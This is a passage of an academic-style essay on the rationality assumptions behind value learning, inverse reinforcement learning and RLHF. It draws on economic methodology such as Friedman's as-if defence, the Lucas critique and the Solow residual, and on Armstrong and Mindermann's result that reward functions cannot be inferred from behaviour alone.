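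On the applicability reading, researchers use Boltzmann's rule only where people choose well. Economics has a precedent in John Stuart Mill, who in 1836 described political economy as treating people as if they wanted only wealth, apart from their dislike of work and taste for immediate luxuries. Mäki reads Mill as claiming both that other motives have little effect on economic behaviour and that the theory is meant for economic behaviour. Mill said explicitly that the theory's conclusions did not apply to conduct in which wealth is not the main object.

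Value learning could similarly limit the assumption of rationality to settings where people choose well. It more or less does this for route planning, where drivers repeat the same trips and find out how long they took. Elsewhere the limit is hard to draw, because judging whether people choose well usually requires knowing what they want, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. It is also hard to enforce, because people ask the same chatbot about recipes and about divorce, and raters may be good judges of answers to one but not the other. Mäki observes that economists seldom state their applicability assumptions or test them systematically, and rely on judgement instead.

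The tractability reading is true, because Boltzmann's rule turns observed choice frequencies into gaps in value with one short formula. That simplicity comes from the mathematics of logarithms and doesn't depend on how well people choose. Whether it excuses the assumption depends on whether a better one is available. Fuller argues that tractability assumptions differ in this respect. Newton's assumption of a single planet has an obvious, truer replacement, which is to assume several planets. But when economists choose an exact curve to represent how people's satisfaction rises with what they consume, every curve they could choose may be false.

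Boltzmann's rule includes assumptions of both sorts. The exponential curve is one of several that would work, and nobody has good grounds for calling it the true one. The assumption that errors are random can often be replaced with a more accurate one. If the researcher learns that the driver is wrong about travel times, they can put the times she believes into the model, and convenience is a poor reason to leave them out.

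That leaves the reading on which Boltzmann's rule is an early step that the field will replace with something better. Skalse and Abate expect every human model to be misspecified outside very narrow domains, so a promise of a fully accurate model is unlikely to be kept. A more modest promise could be enough. Luo and Chua describe three ways to check an idealisation, which are to change something within the model, compare it with another model, or compare it with measurements. Researchers can do the first two with models of people, for instance by adding a factor for present bias. They can also compare predicted choices with measurements, but they have no separate measurement of what people want to check the inferred reward function against.

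It also matters whether a false assumption is put to use before it is corrected. A student who reads the closed-economy chapter isn't harmed by waiting until a later chapter to learn about trade. But if a company releases a machine built on the first version of a human model, the machine acts on that version's mistakes until someone corrects them.

Musgrave suspected that defenders of an assumption move between these readings without noticing. Under criticism, a claim that some factor is negligible becomes a claim about where the theory applies, and then a mere aid to developing it. The same could happen in value learning. A researcher might say that people's errors are small. Shown evidence of hyperbolic discounting, they might reply that the model is meant for simple choices, such as which route to take. When someone points out that engineers train chatbots with the same formula, they might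 call it a first step. The researcher is still defending the same sentence, but no longer using it to claim anything about how people choose.

### Trusting what different false models agree on

In robustness analysis, scientists who cannot replace a false assumption with a true one replace it with a different false one and check whether the conclusion still holds. Levins, who proposed the method for biology, wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He treated a problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but made different simplifications, and trusted the results they had in common.

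One of his examples is the claim that species in unpredictable environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two habitats, and again from one with a continuous range of environments. Both models ignored genetics and assumed that populations move towards whatever suits them best, so he built a third with one gene in two variants, which also supported the claim.

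The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments and measurements, as a general way of telling what is real from what is illusory. He insisted that the different methods of reaching a result be at least partly independent. The most famous case is Avogadro's constant, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Physicists measured it by many unrelated methods and got matching answers, which persuaded them that molecules exist.

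In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue that much of theoretical economics works this way. Their case study is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. To keep the mathematics manageable, Krugman assumed that a fixed fraction of any shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced the melting with costs that rise in a straight line, and changed the formula for consumers' preferences. Industry still gathered in one region when transport was cheap, large factories were efficient and firms had strong control over prices, so the result did not depend on the iceberg assumption.

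Agreement can also come from a falsehood that all the models share. Levins himself gave an example. In the logistic equation, a population x grows according to

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where r is its natural rate of increase and K is the number the environment can support. From this equation one can derive that species with a higher r have smaller populations on average. The same result follows from a quite different model with many predators and prey and no K. But in both models a high r does more than speed up growth when numbers are low. It also makes the population crash faster when numbers are too high, which nobody intended when defining r and which may not be true of real species. A small change to the logistic equation can reverse the result. If outside predators remove a fixed fraction of the population, p, per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p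 = 0.1, that is 500 for r = 0.2 and 800 for r = 0.5, so the faster breeders are now more numerous.

Wimsatt found a similar fault in many models of evolution, according to Kuorikoski and colleagues. The models implied that natural selection between groups has no effect, and he traced their agreement to a bias they all shared. In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober generalised the objection, arguing that a robust result may reflect only what the models have in common. Kuorikoski and colleagues partly agree. They think robustness analysis protects against errors from assumptions that vary between models, but has no value if the shared assumptions have no empirical support.

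Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, thinks they still claim too much. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that you weigh 300 pounds, because your weight causes the readings. No such process connects the world to the conclusions of a set of false models, so even if their shared conclusion is true, its truth doesn't explain why they all reached it. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, in *Buyer beware* (2011), conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, not confirmation. Fuller accepts that it can protect against error, but only when no replacement for the doubtful assumption is clearly best. If a truer assumption is available, scientists should use it instead.

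In value learning, the exact shape of the noise is a suitable assumption to test. An alternative to Boltzmann's exponential rule is that people misjudge the gap between two options by a random amount that follows the ordinary bell curve. Suppose someone picks the better of two books 73% of the time and the better of two films 88% of the time. Their preference about films is twice as strong as their preference about books under Boltzmann's rule and 1.9 times as strong under the bell curve, so the choice of curve hardly affects the conclusion. The choice matters more for very strong preferences. If the person picks the worse of two holidays only once in 22,000 choices, that preference is ten times as strong as the one about books under Boltzmann's rule, but only about six times as strong under the bell curve.

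The driver on the coast road is a different case, because all four models assume that she knows how long each road takes. An observer who uses optimality, Boltzmann rationality, maximum causal entropy or the bell curve will conclude that she likes the coast, but because of that shared assumption, the models' agreement is no evidence that she does. The observer would have to add a model in which the driver's beliefs can be wrong. That model fits her choices equally well and allows that she doesn't care about the coast at all. The observer couldn't tell from the disagreement which model is right, but would know to find out next how long the driver thinks each road takes.

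## The as-if defence in economics

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) argued that economists should judge theories by their predictions. He wrote that asking businessmen how they make decisions tests an economic theory about as well as asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives tests a theory of longevity. If he was right, defenders of the rationality assumption need only check how well it predicts what people choose, not whether it is true.

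### Friedman's argument

Friedman argues that the only relevant test of a theory is whether it predicts the class of events it is meant to predict, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. His first example is the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², which holds in a vacuum. Applying it to a ball dropped from a roof means treating the ball as if it fell in a vacuum, although the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman calls it foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero without specifying the purpose. It is close enough for the ball but not for a feather. The formula also soon fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air there is much thinner, because the ball falls far enough to reach a top speed. The only way to learn where the formula works is to try it, and Friedman counts the list of cases where it works as part of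 the theory.

He then turns to cases where the assumption concerns a purpose. The leaves on a tree are arranged roughly as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot. This assumption correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side. Leaves actually know nothing; they grow better where there is more light. Similarly, one could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the equations of motion, judges every angle by eye and does the calculations in an instant.

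Friedman is mainly interested in the firm. Economists assume that a firm knows its costs and the demand for its products, and expands each activity until the last unit adds as much to costs as to revenue. Hardly any businessman calculates this, and many say they just charge their average cost. Friedman thinks their answer is no more relevant than the billiard player's statement that he "just figures it out".

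Friedman expected as-if theories to work because of a selection argument, which holds that people whose results differed greatly from the predictions would not be in the group the theory describes. A billiard player who couldn't somehow match the calculated shots would not be an expert. A firm that finds profitable behaviour, even by habit or luck, earns the money to expand, while one that doesn't loses money and needs outside help to survive. Friedman gave even more weight to economists' long record of assuming that firms maximise profits without the predictions failing, though he admitted that this record was "extremely hard to document".

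### The F-twist and the used car

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson gave the name "F-twist" to the claim that unrealistic assumptions don't count against a theory if some of its consequences are accurate enough. The blog post *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) explains his objection. A theory's assumptions are among its consequences, so a theory with a false assumption has at least one false consequence. For example, if businessmen calculated the cost of each extra unit, someone should be able to find the calculations. Correct predictions about prices also don't show that the assumptions behind them are true.

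Friedman could accept all of this because he wanted to predict prices and didn't care how firms actually set them. Samuelson's argument shows that a theory with a false assumption has some false implications, but it doesn't show that the predictions economists use are among them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a more damaging objection in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (2012, first published in 1992). Someone buying a used car wants it to drive safely, cheaply and comfortably. By Friedman's reasoning, a road test is the only relevant evidence, so the buyer has no reason to open the hood. But worn brakes may work well on a short test drive. A buyer who could test the car on every future journey wouldn't need to inspect its parts, just as an economist who could check every prediction wouldn't need to examine assumptions. But Hausman points out that people need a theory most where they don't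 yet know whether its predictions are correct.

Friedman partly anticipated this. One of his examples is basing-point pricing, in which firms quote delivered prices as if all their goods were shipped from the same place. Even if economists can predict when an industry will adopt this practice by assuming that its firms seek monopoly profits, Friedman says, that does not show that prosecutors could use the same theory to predict where they will find enough evidence of a conspiracy to go to court. Success at the first task should make prosecutors only somewhat more confident in using the theory for the second, depending on how closely the two tasks are related.

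He also thought that an assumption's success in one area of economics supports using it in another. His example is the hypothesis that employers' prejudices don't affect whom they hire in competitive industries. Economists find this more believable than sociologists do, because they have seen the assumption that employers care only about money work well elsewhere. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, replies that this reasoning works only if the assumption is meant as a true claim about the world. If it is just an idealisation, its earlier success shows that its falsehood did no harm in those cases, but it may well do harm in the next one. The same reply applies to anyone who agrees that the rationality assumption in value learning is false, but cites the success of assuming rational traders in economics as evidence for it.

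### Two meanings of "as if"

Several philosophers think that Friedman was less extreme than his reputation suggests. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, reads Friedman's essay as an "F-Mix" of partly incompatible ideas rather than a single doctrine. In particular, Friedman uses "as if" in two senses. When he treats a ball as if gravity alone acted on it, gravity is real and only the absence of other forces is imaginary. When he treats leaves as if they were seeking sunlight, the seeking is imaginary.

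Mäki also thinks Friedman was wrong to compare profit maximisation to the vacuum. Assuming a vacuum removes a force from the model, while assuming that firms maximise profit adds a motive. The counterpart of assuming a vacuum is assuming that firms have no other motives. That assumption can be false, as the assumption of a vacuum is, even if firms do want profit.

Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman’s “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, similarly distinguishes idealisation from substitution. A physicist who has left out air resistance can add it back and get closer to the truth. The billiard player's imaginary calculations can't be corrected this way, because they replace what the player really does with something of a different kind. A substitution therefore needs a separate reason to expect the same results, and for Friedman's firms that reason is selection.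 Physicists also use substitutions, such as modelling the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, although it consists of separate particles. That model was good enough to help them build the first atomic bombs.

The economist Kevin Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, goes further and argues that Friedman always wanted to find real causes. His evidence comes from Friedman's work with Anna Schwartz on money and business cycles. They imagined discovering that for ninety years the production of dressmakers' pins had peaked and troughed well before the whole economy did. They said that even this would not persuade them that pins drive the business cycle, because pins are a trivial part of the economy and nobody can think of a way for them to move the rest of it. So Friedman did examine a theory's causal mechanism when the theory was absurd enough.

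The sense of "as if" matters a great deal in value learning. The human model resembles the falling ball if people have a reward function and the model merely simplifies their mistakes, but it resembles the leaves if the reward function is itself imaginary. Good predictions can't show which is the case. An algorithm that studied enough trees could infer a reward function for leaves, something like sunlight, and predict their positions well. But acting on that reward function couldn't satisfy the leaves' preferences, because leaves don't have any.

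### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published data showing that wages in Britain had risen faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for prices in the United States and described it as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and stable prices. Picchio's *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered* gives the usual account, in which economists then came to believe that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The economist James Forder disputes this account.

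Friedman argued in a 1968 lecture that this would work only for a while. If a government increases the money supply, people spend more, and firms raise both prices and wages. Workers notice the higher wages first, so more of them take jobs. Once they realise that prices have risen too, they demand higher wages, and unemployment goes back to where it was. He thought the initial effects would last two to five years.

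Suppose, for example, that inflation has varied a little around 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. Unemployment is 5% when inflation is as expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. An economist who studies the records will find that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2)

and this formula will fit every year. A government that wants 3% unemployment therefore aims for 6% inflation. In the first year it succeeds. Then people start to expect 6%, inflation no longer surprises anyone, and unemployment returns to 5%, although the formula still gives 3%. Nothing in the old records could have warned the government, because expectations had never changed while those records were being made.

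Robert Lucas generalised the point in 1976, in what economists now call the Lucas critique. People adapt their behaviour to the policies they live under, so a formula fitted to their behaviour under one policy may fail under another. In the recession of 1973–75, inflation and unemployment rose together, as Friedman's theory implied they could. Picchio quotes two economists who call this "one of the greatest successes of out-of-sample forecasting by a macroeconomist".

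Not every change of policy breaks the old formula, however. Blanchard (1984), in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little sign that the sharp change in American monetary policy in October 1979 had directly affected the Phillips curve by 1982. But Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied more than a century of British data and almost a century of American data and found two major shifts in how wages behaved, one when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and one when the post-war system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the late 1960s. The critique is a reason to check whether a formula will survive a new policy, but it doesn't show that the formula will fail.

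Picchio argues that Friedman could not have criticised the Phillips curve in 1968 if he had followed his own 1953 essay. The curve had been predicting what it was supposed to predict, so a defender could have dismissed Friedman's concern about what workers believed as a complaint about unrealistic assumptions, which by his own account was irrelevant. Picchio concludes that the criticism was right and the essay was wrong.

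Friedman could partly defend his consistency with his own example of the prosecutors. Forecasting unemployment under a steady policy is a different task from forecasting the effect of a new policy, so he could consistently trust the Phillips curve for the first and not the second. But if only predictions counted, he would have had to wait and see whether the curve failed, which by Picchio's reckoning meant keeping quiet for years while governments acted on it. He could warn them in advance only because he had thought about what workers know when they accept a job.

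### Predicting choices and learning what people want

The Lucas critique might seem to support value learning. How often people choose each option is a regularity like the Phillips curve, and it may change as soon as a machine starts to rearrange their options. Their goals should be more stable. After Lucas, many economists tried to build their models from individuals who pursue fixed goals and respond to each new policy. A proponent of value learning could give the same reason for inferring a reward function.

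This works only if the inferred reward function stays the same when circumstances change, and with the wrong human model it may not. The person in the earlier example follows Boltzmann's rule but takes the default without thinking one time in ten. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee by 0.1, and the drinks machine at her office serves coffee unless she presses a button. She gets tea 47% of the time, so an observer who doesn't know about her habit infers that she slightly prefers coffee. If somebody resets the machine to serve tea by default, her share of tea rises to 57%, and the observer infers that she prefers tea by 0.3, about three times the true amount. Her tastes haven't changed, but the observer has mistaken the effect of the default for a preference. A robot that learned from the first arrangement would keep bringing her coffee.

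Friedman's examples also differ from value learning in that he starts with a goal, such as profit or potting the ball, and predicts behaviour from it. A value learner sees the behaviour and has to work out the goal. If a billiard player misses an easy shot, Friedman's theory has made one wrong prediction, which hardly matters if most of the others are right. But an observer who doesn't know the aim of the game and assumes that the player calculates perfectly would have to conclude that the player meant to miss.

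Friedman knew that infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and thought that economists should choose among them for simplicity and fruitfulness. The choice matters little for prediction as long as the theories continue to agree, but it may matter a great deal for value learning. Suppose one theory is that the driver likes the coast, and another is that she mistakenly thinks the coast road is faster. Both predict the same trips, but only if the second is true would she thank a machine for telling her that the other road is faster. Simplicity is not much of a guide here because, as Armstrong points out, the simplest explanations of behaviour include one in which people are fully anti-rational.

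The as-if defence holds for some uses of the rationality assumption. A city that wants to forecast traffic needs to know which roads people will take, not why, and it can compare the forecast with the actual traffic. Similarly, a company that wants a robot to pack boxes as its best worker does can check whether the boxes come out the same. The robot will also copy the worker's mistakes, but this is not a failure when the goal is imitation.

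Even here, the defence covers only conditions like those in which the worker was observed. If the boxes become much heavier, the worker will lift them differently, and the robot can do the same only if it has learned what the worker was trying to achieve. The company is then relying on the reward function in a case it has not tested, and Hausman's objection applies.

Chatbots trained by RLHF can move from one situation to the other during training. Engineers can test the fitted reward function on comparisons they held back. If it predicts those well, the as-if defence covers its use on similar answers. But the engineers then train the chatbot to produce whatever answers score highest, and these may be unlike anything the raters saw. Like the government that aimed for 6% inflation, the engineers are then using a formula to change what people encounter, taking it outside the range in which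 anyone had checked the formula.

The as-if defence fails most clearly for a machine that infers what someone wants and then acts on it in new situations. Its designers can check whether it predicts the person's choices, but Christiano's point about perfect imitation implies that they cannot learn from this check whether it has separated what the person wants from the mistakes the person makes.

### Whether anything selects for rational people

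The selection argument could still justify the assumption if something weeded out people's mistakes as competition is supposed to weed out badly run firms. According to Mäki, the economist Tjalling Koopmans held in 1957 that, even for firms, economists should not accept the argument without studying how selection works.

Selection can produce rules that suit only the conditions in which they survived. Suppose that raising prices by 1% reduces a shop's sales by about 5%. The most profitable price is then 25% above the cost of each item. Shops that always add 25% out of tradition will do well, and an economist can treat them as if they had calculated the markup. If customers become less sensitive to price, so that a 1% rise reduces sales by only 3%, the best markup is 50%. The traditional shops will keep adding 25% until they learn from competitors or losses, and the economist's predictions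 will be wrong until then.

Most personal decisions aren't under even this much selection pressure. A driver who takes the slower road gets home a little late and still drives the next day. Practice can partly replace selection when people make the same choice often and quickly see the result, as billiard players and commuters do. This gives some reason to assume near-rationality in route planning, or when a robot learns from an expert at a task with a visible score. But people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and never find out how the alternative would have turned out.

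Competition may also select for the wrong thing, because it rewards profit whatever the firm's owner values. An owner who pays generous wages because she cares about her staff may be acting rationally on her values, and may go bankrupt for it. If, as Friedman hypothesised, competition stops employers' prejudices from affecting whom they hire, it makes their behaviour easier to predict but their values harder to detect. Someone who inferred a reward function from the surviving firms would learn that the firms pursued profit, but not which owners were prejudiced.

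## Using a false assumption to measure something hidden

An economist who forecasts prices can later check the forecast against the actual prices. Other economists use false models to measure things that nobody records, such as an industry's productivity growth, and have no true figure to check their answer against. Their work is the closest precedent for value learning, because a reward function is also a hidden quantity that researchers calculate from what they can observe.

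### The Solow residual

Productivity growth is growth in output that doesn't come from using more labour or capital. In 1957, the economist Robert Solow proposed measuring it by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by how much that input contributes. Economists call the remainder the Solow residual. *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks, 2005) examines Solow's method and two others that developed from it.

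The weights are the difficult part. In theory, labour's weight is the wage bill divided by the value of output at marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. Firms report their wage bills but not their marginal costs. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, so that he could use labour's share of revenue instead. He also assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The weights then add up to one, so anyone who knows labour's weight also knows capital's. If s is labour's share of revenue,

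productivity growth = output growth − s × labour growth − (1 − s) × capital growth

Suppose an industry's output and labour both grow by 5% in a year, its capital stays the same, and wages take 60% of revenue. The residual is 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2%. But if the firms face little competition and charge 1.5 times their marginal cost, labour's true weight is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and productivity has grown by only 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5%.

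Nobody could find the mistake by checking the industry's accounts. The figures for output, labour, capital and wages are all correct, and the contributions add up to exactly 5% under either assumption. The whole error of 1.5 percentage points is in the estimate of productivity growth, the only number that can't be looked up.

IRL has the same weakness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed human model is wrong, the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own. Rawat and Rust note that the same happens when the observer is wrong about the person's beliefs, as with the driver on the coast road.

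*The Artifact and the Experimental Report* quotes a passage in which Solow calls an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and says that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. Perfect competition is crucial in this sense. In the example, if price were 1.67 times marginal cost instead of 1.5, productivity would not have grown.

Hindriks argues that Solow made his two assumptions for tractability and probably believed neither. Solow left farming out of his calculations partly because constant returns seemed least plausible there. He described having to assume competition as a drawback of his method, writing that "every additional bit of information has its price."

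### How Hall and Roeger relaxed the assumption

By the 1980s economists had noticed that the Solow residual rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall suspected that much of this pattern came from the assumption of perfect competition. Suppose the industry in the example really charges 1.5 times marginal cost, and its productivity grows by 0.5% every year. In the recession after the boom, it cuts its labour by 5% and its output falls by 4%.

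| | Boom | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour | 5% | −5% |
| Growth in output | 5% | −4% |
| Inferred productivity growth, if price equals marginal cost | 2% | −1% |
| Inferred productivity growth, if price is 1.5 times marginal cost | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Someone who assumed perfect competition would conclude that the industry had become more productive in the boom and less productive in the recession. Hall dropped that assumption and looked for the mark-up, the ratio of price to marginal cost, at which productivity growth no longer followed the business cycle. In this example, that mark-up is 1.5.

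To do this he also had to assume that productivity grows at a constant rate apart from random variation. A random improvement in productivity may itself lead firms to hire, which would distort a simple comparison of hiring and output. Hall therefore also needed data on outside events that change employment without changing productivity. A surge in military orders might be one. Hall admitted that such events are hard to find, and the economist Werner Roeger later suggested that a poor choice of events could have made Hall's estimates of mark-ups too high.

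Hall's new assumption was controversial. Real-business-cycle theorists think that changes in productivity cause booms and recessions. They could accept the third row of the table as true and conclude that the industry has no market power. Hall conceded that the main evidence was consistent with both views, and that the choice depended on how plausible one found large, sudden changes in productivity. He thought such changes were unimportant. In Hindriks's terms, constant productivity growth was a negligibility assumption for Hall, but a real-business-cycle theorist could adopt it only for tractability, if at all.

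In 1995 Roeger found a way to do without it. His method relied on a theoretical result from 1986, when Charles Hulten showed that economists can also calculate productivity growth from prices. If an industry's wages and capital costs rise faster than the price of its product, it must be getting more out of each worker and machine. Under Solow's assumptions the price-based residual should equal the original one, but in practice the two differed. Roeger showed that market power would produce such a difference, and that productivity growth affects both residuals equally. Subtracting one from the other therefore removes productivity growth and leaves an equation for the mark-up:

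difference between the residuals = L × (growth in revenue − growth in capital costs)

L is the Lerner index, the fraction of the price that exceeds marginal cost. Suppose that in the boom year wages rise by 2.56%, while the price of capital and the price of the product rise by 2%. The price-based residual is 0.6 × 2.56 + 0.4 × 2 − 2, or about 0.33%, which is 1.67 points below the original residual of 2%. Revenue has grown by 7% and capital costs by 2%, a difference of 5 points, so L is 1.67 / 5, or one third. Marginal cost is therefore two thirds of the price, so the price is 1.5 times marginal cost, as before.

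Roeger's correction explained more than 90% of the difference between the two residuals in American manufacturing. It also dealt with an error that Hall had played down. If people work harder in a boom without working longer hours, this distorts both residuals equally, so subtracting one from the other removes the error. But Roeger needed figures for changes in the cost of capital, which are hard to obtain because nobody knows in advance how long a machine will last or how much of its cost to assign to each product.

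Both men kept the assumption of constant returns, although Hall's own results were evidence against it. Under constant returns, a firm that charges 1.5 times marginal cost keeps a third of its revenue as pure profit. Hall found high mark-ups in industries with low profits and concluded that constant returns did not hold in those industries.

Roeger's mark-ups were substantially lower than Hall's. In much later work on 60 industries, Hall found a typical Lerner index of 0.15, which means a price about 1.18 times marginal cost. With that mark-up, productivity growth in the example would be 1.5%, compared with 0.5% for a mark-up of 1.5.

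Nobody could settle such disagreements by looking up the true mark-ups. Roeger argued that his estimates were statistically more precise than Hall's and closer to those from other methods, such as a study of the American car industry. Hindriks thinks these checks were not enough, which made it more important for the assumptions to be true. Because economists could not check their measurements directly, they tried to make them more accurate by using fewer false assumptions.

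This precedent gives value learning some support, since economists started from a false assumption and learned to correct for it. But they needed more than the original figures to do so. Hall added a belief about what causes booms, and Roeger added prices and a theorem. They also had good reason to think that what they were looking for existed. Hindriks explains that economists who call marginal cost unobservable usually mean that nobody has reliable figures for it. By contrast, it is disputed whether people have a reward function at all.

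### Planners and rewards

Value learning has a counterpart to the choice between Hall's view and the real-business-cycle view, but with far more possible answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, so it includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour, which they write as π, covers what the person would do in every possible situation:

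p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π completely and can predict everything the person will do. The observer still cannot work out R, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces π. Knowing π therefore rules out no reward function.

All of the following explanations fit what the driver on the coast road does.

| How she chooses | What she wants | What a machine acting on this would do |
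|---|---|---|
| Rationally | To drive along the coast | Take the coast road |
| Anti-rationally, always picking what she likes least | To avoid the coast | Take the inland road, however slow |
| By fixed habit, whatever she wants | Nothing | Have no reason to prefer either road |
| Rationally, but with a false belief about travel times | To arrive quickly | Take whichever road is faster |

The anti-rational explanation fits the observed behaviour because its errors about the planner and the reward cancel. If a planner p applied to a reward R produces some behaviour, the opposite planner applied to −R produces the same behaviour.

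Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The machine cannot rule out that reward function, because the person's behaviour is consistent with all of them.

They also mention a present-day case, in which a company shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they really like it. Every purchase also fits another account, in which the advertisements overrode people's judgement without changing what they wanted.

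IRL has a milder ambiguity even when the human model is correct. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a potential, which is a number assigned to each state. Suppose we pay someone 5 for arriving at the office and charge them 5 for leaving. If we ignore discounting, the payment and the charge cancel over every round trip, so the person has no reason to behave differently. An observer can often resolve this ambiguity by watching the same person in other circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify the rewards up to a constant.

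Observing a person in a new environment doesn't help to identify their planner, because each candidate pair of planner and reward function already agrees with their behaviour in every situation. Hall could find the mark-up by comparing a boom with a recession because he assumed it was a single number that was the same in both years. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to be any rule, so no amount of data would be enough. Researchers who describe a bias by one number, such as the factor b for present bias, are in a position more like Hall's, as long as they haven't left out any other bias the person has.

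### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and argue that choosing the simplest pair does not identify the right one.

A program that describes both a planner and a reward function can easily produce the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But anyone with a program for the behaviour can turn it into a useless pair by adding a line or two. One such pair has a planner that always follows the program and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another has a reward function that gives 1 for the action the program outputs and 0 for any other, and a planner that takes the action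 with the highest immediate reward. Both pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it would have to include the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price came from the digits and how much from liking the product. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds in response to arguments, so a program would need still more information to specify whose judgement it follows.

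One could object that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty starting point plus a law listing everything that will ever happen, but physicists still look for simple laws. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might also describe the person's real wants, beliefs and biases, in which case useless pairs built from that program would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. This objection weakens the conjecture, because an explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest one available.

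But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity barely distinguishes a reasonable pair from its opposite. The program for the opposite pair needs only two extra minus signs, and a different programming language could reverse that difference. Yet a machine that acted on −R instead of R would do the opposite of what the person wants.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Requiring the simplest possible reward function selects one that is zero everywhere, and requiring a simple planner allows one that just takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that useless pairs of planner and reward function still did well.

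### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that no observation of behaviour could establish. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

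The paper leaves finding a minimal set to later work, but tries one approach in an appendix. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which would lose only if Bob held one particular pair of cards. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he does have them. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the program's parts are correctly labelled by what they do, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

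*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives examples of normative assumptions, such as that people are at least weakly rational, that a particular case of being swayed by an irrelevant number is a bias, and that people often fail to think of options they have never seen. Assuming weak rationality would be enough to rule out the driver who always picks what she likes least.

The result's practical importance depends on how many such assumptions a machine needs. Armstrong denies that the result is a form of radical scepticism. In the optimistic case he describes, a few labelled examples give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can learn the rest from novels, encyclopaedias and psychology papers. Without the examples, it could predict that a psychologist would call something a bias, but would have no reason to treat the psychologist's statement as true.

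In his pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too similar for a few examples to separate them. For example, being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally close to having a taste for something. The program would sort the labelled cases correctly but make large mistakes on the unlabelled ones. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories are poorly defined.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone's preferences should be the same in both, so a mismatch between actions and approval is evidence of bias. For example, a person may watch television all evening but approve of a plan in which they go running. The idea resembles Roeger's use of two residuals, in which whatever the two measures share drops out, including any error that affects both. For example, the driver both takes the coast road and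 approves of taking it because she wrongly believes it is faster, so the comparison would not reveal her error.

The theorem rules out learning what people want without any assumptions, which hardly anyone proposes to do. Boltzmann rationality is already a normative assumption, and a much stronger one than weak rationality. So researchers have to defend the assumption on grounds other than its predictions.

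### How errors about a person become false values

Observers who assume that people are roughly rational can still misjudge what those people value. In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer may misunderstand what a person can do, what they know, or what they are planning.

An observer who wrongly thinks that someone could take an action may infer that the person strongly prefers to avoid it. For example, a woman who uses a wheelchair never takes the train because her station has no lift. An observer who doesn't know about the lift would conclude that she dislikes trains. It can also be hard to tell what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. An observer has to decide whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values before inferring them from it.

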